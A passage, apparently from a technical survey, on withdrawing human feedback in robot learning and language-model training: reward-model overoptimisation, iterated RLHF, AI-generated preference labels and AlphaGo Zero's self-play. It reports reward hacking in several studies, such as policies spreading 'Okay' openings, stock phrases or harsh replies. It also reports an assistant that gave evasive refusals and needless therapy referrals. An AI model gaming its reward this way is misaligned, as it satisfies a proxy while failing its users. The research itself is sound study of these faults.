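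*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that when software requests help, its thresholds for doing so control how often operators intervene. Raising a threshold can therefore lower the intervention rate even if the policy has not improved.

### Late and inconsistent takeovers

Individual operators are also inconsistent about when to step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. All the videos showed failures, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms, and operators might behave differently with a real robot.

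Inconsistent timing matters most when an algorithm treats a takeover as a sign of failure. GAINS gives a penalty of −1 to the step just before a takeover, so if the operator reacts late, it can penalize the wrong action. GAINS therefore learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, and favors actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable.

Timing also affects what a policy can learn from a correction. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that had to open a drawer, grasp an object in an unfamiliar position and put it in place. An expert program took over at different times, but the amount of expert data stayed the same. When the expert took over immediately, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time. When it waited until step 80, success rose to 78%, because less of the data covered things the robot could already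 do.

Waiting too long to intervene can also waste the expert's effort. The same study simulated a human operator with a rule that took over only after signs of failure. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model, the resulting policies did worse than policies trained on complete demonstrations. A real operator might anticipate trouble better than this rule did.

After each takeover, Zhao and colleagues' system adjusts how early it asks for help. If the expert first had to undo the robot's last movement, the system asks earlier next time. If the policy would have chosen the same actions as the expert, the system waits longer. The developer can therefore see whether the help was needed, which the intervention rate alone does not show.

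### Testing the policy without help

Counting the policy's successes when it acts alone tests competence more directly. In its real-world experiments, GAINS counts any episode with human help as a failure, so an operator's help cannot raise the score. The unassisted periods in UniIntervene++ provide similar evidence throughout training, although the policy can pass one by making enough progress along the path, without finishing the task.

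HIL-SERL's perfect scores came from tests after training, with varied starting positions. Luo and colleagues also disturbed the robots by moving the motherboard during an insertion or forcing a gripper open. The robots recovered in the examples shown, but the paper gives no success rates for the tests with disturbances.

Liu et al. varied the starting position of a plug by up to 3 centimetres in each direction and tested the policy without help. AutoSERL did better than a version with no interventions. However, Liu et al. had left the automatic help on throughout training, because varying the position affected how often it was triggered, so the experiment does not show whether their stopping rule would have worked under these conditions.

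Zhang and colleagues measured recovery more systematically, with 100 trials per method on each of four simulated tasks. GAINS recovered from disturbances in 80.3% of trials on average, outperforming HIL-SERL by 43%. The disturbances lasted only two to ten steps, and adapting to a new object or workplace could be harder.

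## Reward models frozen or refreshed in language-model training

Once people stop comparing a language model's answers, the reward model's score is the only guide left in training. A robot's success can still be judged from the task after its operator stops intervening, but a language model trained on human comparisons has no such check. The Atari agents showed that a reward model's score can keep rising while true performance falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and experiments with language models have measured how far a policy can be optimised before true performance starts to fall.

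### A large model in place of people

Tracing the decline with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, because they would have to assess answers from many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of those labels. They then trained a language model against a frozen proxy and tracked the gold scores of its answers, which were not used in this training.

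At first both scores rose. Later the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the logarithm is natural. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to distribution shift.

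The peak comes where the slope of the curve is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0

log d = α/β − 1

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the gain in true reward over the starting model equals β × d. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the starting model as the peak.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2 (made-up values). The peak is at d = exp(3 − 1), or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55.

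| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

In this example, a developer who stops at a KL divergence of 25, less than half the best value, loses only 6% of the possible gain.

In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. If β in the example drops from 0.2 to 0.15, the best gain doubles to 3.0 and the peak moves to a KL divergence of 403, the same point at which the policy trained against the weaker reward model had lost all its gains. Small differences in the quality of a frozen reward model can therefore greatly change how far a policy can safely train against it.

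At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

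Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, declines with these methods too and fits the same formula.

### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues also found that more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but α and β changed too irregularly to give a formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

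Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, trained small reward models on the labels, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each one. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but growth in proportion to the number of labels fitted badly.

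Under the square-root rule, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels comes from the first 10,000 or so. The theory behind the rule also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so it should rise by roughly 2.3 when the number of labels grows tenfold. All the labels in this experiment were for answers from one fixed model. A developer with a large stock of old comparisons therefore has little to gain from more of the same kind, though Aouad and colleagues did not test whether newer ones would do better.

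### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the better of two replies at each turn. They tested newer comparisons by updating the models roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round, they collected comparisons of their best policy's replies, added these to the earlier data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

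To test whether newer labels were better and not just more numerous, they trained two policies on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of these, plus 15,000 comparisons of replies that an early reward model had selected and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the original model's replies, 70% for the selected replies and 67% for replies from the weekly rounds. It had trained on all three kinds, so a lack of data from the later rounds cannot explain the decline. Bai and colleagues conclude that good replies are harder to tell apart.

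They also tested for overoptimisation without collecting more labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. This test can miss a fault that both halves of the data share.

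An earlier version of the assistant, for example, often told users to seek therapy or professional help if they expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two, so the reward model had learned what to avoid but had seen few thoughtful replies to difficult requests. More such labels would not have supplied them. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply in future.

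### Five versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar routine on a larger scale. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches while training five successive versions of its chat model. According to the paper, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new version's answers, so Meta gathered comparisons from the latest version before each new round of training. The paper gives no figure for how quickly accuracy degrades.

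A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on how difficult the comparison is. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with people on 80.7% of the pairs in which they had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. As a policy's answers become more uniformly good, more comparisons may be this difficult.

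Meta stopped asking people to write example answers after collecting 27,540, because a check of 180 examples found that the model's own answers were often just as good. It spent the money on human comparisons of answers instead. Checking the model's answers against people's is a more direct test of competence than counting training steps, although 180 examples is a small sample.

Meta trained the third version of Llama 2-Chat only on the best answers from the second version, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta suspected that it had forgotten earlier skills. Adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data fixed the problem.

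As a safeguard, Meta also scored its models with a second reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, possibly because of the regular updates. Each labelling round included answers from both the new version and the previous one, so Meta could use the same human judgements to train the next reward model and to check whether the policy had improved.

### Four simulated rounds

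Neither company tested which parts of its routine mattered. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β × d × log k to the final true reward. Each extra round would therefore add less, with the second adding 0.69 × β × d, the third 0.41 × β × d and the fourth 0.29 × β × d. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

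Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models and a gold model in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
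| Which reward model to use | Latest only, or a combination of all so far | Little difference with small reward models; combinations improved with larger ones |
| Where each policy starts | The original model, the previous policy, or a blend | The original model |

In the first round, true reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence under every method of choosing the comparisons, provided each policy started from the original model. One of these methods trained the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. The first reward model was trained on the same number, so newer labels helped even without an increase in their number. Keeping the old comparisons too gave the best results, but it meant training on four times as much data by the end.

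Newer labels did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy, average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become less varied, which left it less able to change. Blending it with its starting point helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Anthropic and Meta had avoided this problem by training a fresh policy in each round.

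Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, regardless of the researchers' design choices. In every round, the proxy's scores moved away from the gold model's at high KL divergence. A developer who stops collecting comparisons after a few good rounds has a better reward model than at the start, but it is frozen and can still be overoptimised.

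### Penalties in place of new comparisons

Researchers at Sword Health, a digital health company, have tried to correct a frozen reward model without asking people for more judgements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, Dynalize, which they tested on clinical counselling and creative writing, two tasks with no answer key. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, and the writing one from people's preferences between stories.

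Every five training steps, a large language model checks 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then add one penalty to a list, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. An answer that scores 2 but triggers three penalties gets 0.5, less than an answer that scores 1 and triggers none. A penalty comes off the list when no sampled answer triggers it. The reward model trained on human feedback still supplies the main score, unlike in methods that use AI-written labels.

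The table shows quality according to outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench for writing (from 0 to 100).

| Task | Training | Best quality | Quality at step 200 | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
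| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the lower reward-model score produced the better answers. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it appears, so "Okay" spread just as fast with it until a penalty targeted the word.

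AI judges scored both benchmarks, and the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties. Two other AI judges also favoured Dynalize in counselling. No psychologist rated the finished counsellor, so the evidence that it improved is weaker than it would be with a human evaluation.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalties with an answer that triggered at least one, and added them to the original set of roughly 30,000 comparisons. When a policy trained against the new reward model alone, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model again gave better results.

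This shows that correcting a list of known exploits may not be enough. It leaves open whether fresh human comparisons would fail, because psychologists did not judge the new pairs and the researchers retrained the reward model only once. Wolf and colleagues' simulated labels came from the gold model, so they could correct faults that nobody had listed.

### Signs that a reward model is out of date

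The clearest sign that a reward model has become unreliable is that its scores rise while human evaluations stay flat or fall. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a new version's answers score about 1 point higher than the old version's, people should prefer them about 73% of the time. If people prefer them only 55% of the time, the reward model is overrating the change. Measuring the preference rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 comparisons, which would cost at least about $400 at Lambert's prices. Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions, partly because of distribution shift.

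Once quality has started to fall, waiting for more evidence may not help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that in best-of-n, under fairly general conditions, average true reward has at most one turning point, so if it rises and then falls, generating more answers will not bring it back up. The proof does not cover reinforcement learning, but Gao and colleagues' fitted curve has the same shape.

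Growing KL divergence is an easier warning to get, since developers can calculate it without labels. But no single value is a safe limit. The KL divergence at which quality peaks depends on the reward model, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some exploits also barely affect it. If a model begins 1% of its replies with "Okay" before training and 60% afterwards, that change alone can add as little as 2 to the KL divergence.

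Falling accuracy on fresh comparisons is harder to interpret, because the reward model may be out of date or the answers may have improved and become harder to tell apart. A developer can separate the two causes by training a new reward model on some of the fresh comparisons and testing both models on the rest. If the new model does clearly better, the old one is out of date, but if both do equally badly, the comparisons may be difficult. Accuracy on an old test set is much less informative. Sword Health's original and repaired reward models scored 78.5% and 78.6% on their old test set, and policies learned to exploit both.

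## AI judgements in place of human labels

A developer who cannot afford fresh human comparisons can have a language model pick the better of two answers, then train a reward model on its choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used this method to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harmlessness. The models judged answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution.

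### Critique, revision and comparison

Bai and colleagues started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, but which would also help with dangerous requests. Training then went as follows:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model receives a principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and criticises its own answer. It might point out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy.
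3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It repeats the critique and revision until it has four revisions for each prompt.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, along with a principle for choosing between them, and estimates the probability that each is the better one.
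6. A reward model trains on these probabilities and on human comparisons for helpfulness.
7. The model from step 4 becomes the policy, and reinforcement learning trains it against the reward model.

The largest model revised its answers about as well without critiques, and many of the critiques it wrote were inaccurate or exaggerated. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

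The probabilities in step 5 mattered more. If the feedback model gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, points above B. At 99%, the best gap is 4.6 points, and if the label simply marks A as better, with no probability, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and the resulting policies gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the policies' behavior.

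### What people still supplied

| Ingredient | From people | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmful prompts for the revision stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Principles | 16 for revisions, 16 for comparisons | 0 |
| Comparisons to evaluate the trained models | 18,409 | 0 |

AI supplied 57% of the comparisons that trained the reward model. People still decided what counted as harmless, supplied every helpfulness label and judged the finished models.

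Bai and colleagues tested whether AI could do the labelling by giving language models 438 comparisons that researchers had prepared. When they reasoned step by step, the largest models approached the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The signal for withdrawing human labels was therefore how often the models agreed with the researchers on a small set of questions.

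In the final evaluation, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison favoured the AI labels. The human labels came from an earlier project, whose crowdworkers had judged only how harmful a reply was and had often rewarded a refusal to discuss the subject. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and they had designed the AI method with this standard in mind. The result still illustrates a practical advantage of written principles, which a developer can change by editing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

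Too much training against the new reward model produced reward hacking. The policy's replies became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or most of them included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. They also found that using 16 principles produced a more robust reward model than using the same one for every label.

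According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook, Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI to train its Claude models and has updated the constitution. It has also experimented with principles written by outside groups.

### AI and human labels on the same tasks

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of changing who does the labelling, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. The researchers used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of answers that people had already labelled, then trained one policy on each set of labels, both starting from the smallest version of PaLM 2. The labelling model sometimes favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers had it judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

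| Task | Human evaluators' measure | Policy from human labels | Policy from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks were small enough to be chance, but the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Part of the improvement in summaries came from length. After a correction for length, evaluators preferred the two policies to the starting model 61% and 59% of the time. Training on both sets of labels did no better than training on the human labels alone.

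The policies performed similarly even though the AI often disagreed with people. With its best instructions, it agreed with them on 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of the summary pairs, but evaluators still preferred a policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time.

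Lee and colleagues also compared detailed and simple instructions for labelling summaries. The detailed instructions produced labels that agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on those labels predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, evaluators still preferred the policy from the detailed instructions 59% of the time. A developer who chose by the reward model's accuracy would have picked the wrong policy. The experiment covered only two policies, so it suggests that reward model accuracy can mislead but gives little evidence that label agreement with people is a more reliable measure.

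### Random and systematic mistakes

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Noise and bias can produce the same average agreement rate. Suppose a dataset covers ten kinds of question, and people pick the worse answer 20% of the time on every kind. The better answer still wins 80 comparisons out of 100, so the reward model learns to score it ln(80/20), or 1.39, points higher. Suppose instead that an AI labeller is always right on eight kinds of question and always wrong on the other two. It is also right 80% of the time overall, but the reward model learns the wrong preference for those two kinds, and reinforcement learning will train the policy to satisfy it.

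Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found a bias of this sort in language models' predictions of what people like. They collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, ranked the answers to each question by votes, and asked language models to write answers at four levels of popularity. When asked for more popular answers, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, popularity was more associated with emotional appeal and memorable wording, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. A rule that predicted the intended popularity of the AI answers did about as well as guessing when it was used to predict the popularity of real ones.

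Votes measure engagement, and an entertaining answer may be less useful than a carefully argued one. The study also had models write answers rather than choose between them. It therefore shows only how a labeller could consistently reward a quality that readers value less, not that AI labels make assistants worse.

More AI labels will not remove a consistent bias. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for statistical estimates that combine AI guesses with human judgements. If the share of trusted labels is negligible, the estimate may not approach the truth however much data arrives. Suppose people prefer short answers in 60% of cases but an AI labeller reports 70%. A million AI labels will still give 70%. If people also label 400 of these cases and prefer short answers in 61% of them, while the AI reports 71% for the same 400, the developer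 can subtract the ten-point difference from 70% and recover 60%. The theorem covers such estimates, not the training of a policy, but it gives a reason to keep some human labels as anchor labels.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

A developer who keeps some human labels must then decide which ones. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find the AI labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. They then subtracted the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o had rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o had chosen.

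If the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 and the rejected one 1, the difference is 2, and the label fits the general pattern in GPT-4o's choices. If the scores are 1.0 and 0.9, they give little support for the choice, so the pair may go to a person. If the difference is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern, and the system reverses it without human review. The actual cut-offs depend on the distribution of differences.

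The next reward model trains on the human labels and the most convincing AI ones. Its training set omits many of the uncertain pairs and repeats each human label several times to give it more weight. Running this process for several rounds beat collecting all the human labels at once by up to 4.2 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend giving each human label more weight at first and less as human labels accumulate. To save labour, they ran the rounds on a quarter of the data and had the final reward model label the rest.

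People labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 7% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. This raised agreement with human choices on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained policies on each set of labels and measured how often a judge preferred the policies to the starting model.

| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
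|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with a random 6–7% from people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people where labels looked doubtful | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone did almost as well as human labels for summaries, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but brought no improvement over the starting model for dialogue. Choosing which pairs people labelled helped on both tasks, and the resulting policies scored higher than those trained entirely on human labels. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the policies, so people might rank them differently.

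The human labels were needed but were not enough on their own. In a separate test, five rounds without any human labels left agreement on the dialogue data at about 75%. Adding human labels without the extra weight and without removing uncertain pairs left it at about 76%, while the full method reached 88%.

This approach finds labels that do not fit GPT-4o's general pattern. If GPT-4o consistently misjudges a kind of question, the reward model will learn the mistake as part of the pattern and give the wrong labels a large positive difference. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the most convincing labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a labeller that got the whole task wrong, but it could easily miss a narrower fault. If 1% of the convincing labels share a mistake, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them,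 and a single disagreement would look like ordinary noise.

### Human gold and AI silver

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open reward models built using human labels mainly to guide and test AI labellers. The paper calls the human-verified labels gold and the AI labels silver. A reward model is trained on the silver labels and tested on the gold ones to find its errors. The system then looks for unverified pairs similar to those the model got wrong, and several language models label them after seeing related gold examples.

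The number of similar pairs the system retrieves depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the human's choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the system retrieves eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. One human label can therefore direct several AI labels to the kind of pair the reward model judges poorly.

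Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. People then left the process, and the system filtered tens of millions more using the best reward model so far, the AI labellers, and a second reward model trained only on gold labels. It kept 26 million of the 40 million total pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on these averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

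Tests of a single round suggest that the human labels produced much of the improvement. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI filtering. Liu and colleagues report unsatisfactory results from fully automatic filtering, though they could not afford to try the latest reasoning models at scale.

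Here the researchers withdrew people once the planned rounds were complete. They checked each round against a separate set of human labels, but the results did not affect the process. The gold reward model remained, and it received no new human judgements from then on.

### From better labels to better policies

HyPER, the method in Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences*, predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels. It then sends each comparison to a person or an AI according to the mixture with the best predicted performance. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that HyPER's experiments covered reward models and best-of-n selection but did not establish whether the gains carry over to trained policies.

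Reinforcement learning could change the result because it can move the policy towards answers that were rare or absent when people and AI labelled the data, whereas best-of-n only chooses among answers the model already writes. Lee and colleagues' comparison of two sets of instructions also shows that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy.

Ding and colleagues took this step with their own method, which decides whose preferences to ask about. A small language model first guesses what each of many simulated people would prefer. Three larger models from different families make their own guesses, and the system estimates the small model's error as

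s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

where p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and μ is the average probability from the larger models. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.3, the estimated error is 0.57. If both are 0.9, it is only 0.09. The system asks for the true label where the error looks largest, and can give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts poorly.

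Policies trained with true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI guesses for the rest achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement gained by replacing all the AI guesses with true labels. An established method for choosing comparisons achieved 50% to 59%. The people were simulated using profiles with synthetic preferences, so the experiment tests the method for choosing labels but not the reliability of real labellers. In a small check by 13 human raters, answers from the policy trained with partial true labels had about the same average rank as those from a policy trained entirely on true labels, though the fully labelled policy came first more often.

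### Agreement as a reason to switch

Most of these methods rely on agreement between AI and people, to justify replacing human labels or to measure what was lost by doing so. Average agreement can hide a serious problem in a rare but important category. Suppose an AI agrees with people on 80% of ordinary requests and on 40% of conversations about self-harm, which make up 5% of the data. Its overall agreement is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%. A random sample of 500 pairs would contain about 25 from self-harm conversations, too few to measure agreement more precisely than to within about 19 percentage points, so a developer would need to sample that category separately.

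A high average can also hide lower accuracy for some people. In one of Ding and colleagues' datasets, the AI guesses averaged an accuracy score of 81.9 out of 100, but only 77.1 for the worst-represented tenth of the simulated people. Adding true labels for 20% of the comparisons raised these scores to 90.4 and 87.5. Doubling the priority of a chosen group without protecting anyone else raised that group's score by a further nine or ten points, but lowered both the overall average and the score of the worst-represented tenth. When human labels are limited, developers therefore have to choose whose preferences the policy should learn most accurately.

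Developers often compare the AI's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, which can also be misleading on contested questions. Lee and colleagues, for instance, compared their AI's 78% agreement on summaries with an estimate of 73% to 77% between human annotators. But suppose 85% of people prefer answer A and 15% prefer B. Two people chosen at random agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, while an AI that always picks A agrees with a random person 85% of the time. The AI's rate is higher even though its labels never reflect the minority's view. Lee and colleagues also measured the AI's agreement only on summaries for which the annotators had been highly confident, so the 78% is weak evidence about contested ones.

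An AI labeller's agreement with people, like a reward model's accuracy, may fall as the policy changes, so a developer would have to keep comparing the AI's labels with human labels on recent answers.

### Errors shared by judge and policy

An AI judge may be least reliable on the answers of the policy it is training, which are the ones that matter most. Lambert cites research showing that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. A judge that learned from the same data as the policy may also have learned the same falsehoods. Suppose 10% of the policy's answers contain a mistake. If the judge misses 20% of these mistakes at random, 2% of all answers will be faulty but approved. If it has learned most of the same falsehoods as the policy and misses 90% of the mistakes, that share rises to 9%. A test of agreement on other models' answers might not reveal the difference.

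A model can still be a useful judge of a closely related model. Anthropic used its own models to judge each other, and Lee and colleagues' small PaLM 2 judge improved a policy of the same size and family, according to human evaluators. A model can also judge its own answers throughout training, though this makes shared errors harder to avoid. But none of these experiments compared a related judge with an equally capable unrelated one, so they do not show how much the relationship harms the judgements.

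Using several judges may help. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several language models to limit any one model's influence, and Ding and colleagues used models from three families. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all reward detailed explanation over a direct answer, a unanimous verdict will look more trustworthy than it is.

### Human labels contain errors too

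Supporters of AI feedback can reply that the human labels it replaces are also flawed. The annotators agreed on 73% to 77% of summary comparisons, and when they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, if there was a right answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that their policies outscored those trained on human labels alone because their method filtered out noisy human judgements.

The strongest evidence comes from Skywork-Reward-V2. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code. Quick human labels improved the score little more than AI filtering did in the same project, but careful labels made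 with these tools improved it far more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter procedure's fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

Human mistakes can also be systematic. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies so consistently that the assistant trained on their labels became evasive, which is an exception to Lambert's rule that human data has low bias. An AI labeller given a better principle avoided this bias.

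Low agreement between AI and human labels can mean that the AI is wrong, that the people are wrong, or that they reasonably disagree. Experts could help separate these cases by examining a sample of the disagreements without knowing which labels came from the AI. Lee and colleagues favour testing the labels' usefulness more directly, by training a policy on them and having people evaluate its answers. This takes more work than counting agreements, but it also measures the effect of the labellers' mistakes after reinforcement learning.

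## Removing human data where answers can be checked

Some tasks need no human or AI judge because a short program can check the result. Go is a clear example. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone.

### Go without human games

Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. One of these versions beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

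*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero improved from random moves. Before each move, a search program used the neural network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the network trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

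After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Removing human games does not explain the whole margin, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

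That test compares self-play with pure imitation. A match against AlphaGo Master comes closer to isolating the effect of human data, because Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11.

Removing human data was safe in Go because the rules determine the score of any finished game, however strange its moves. This check therefore stays reliable under distribution shift, as play improves from beginner to superhuman level. Winning was also exactly what the developers wanted, so an unexpected way to win counted as skill.

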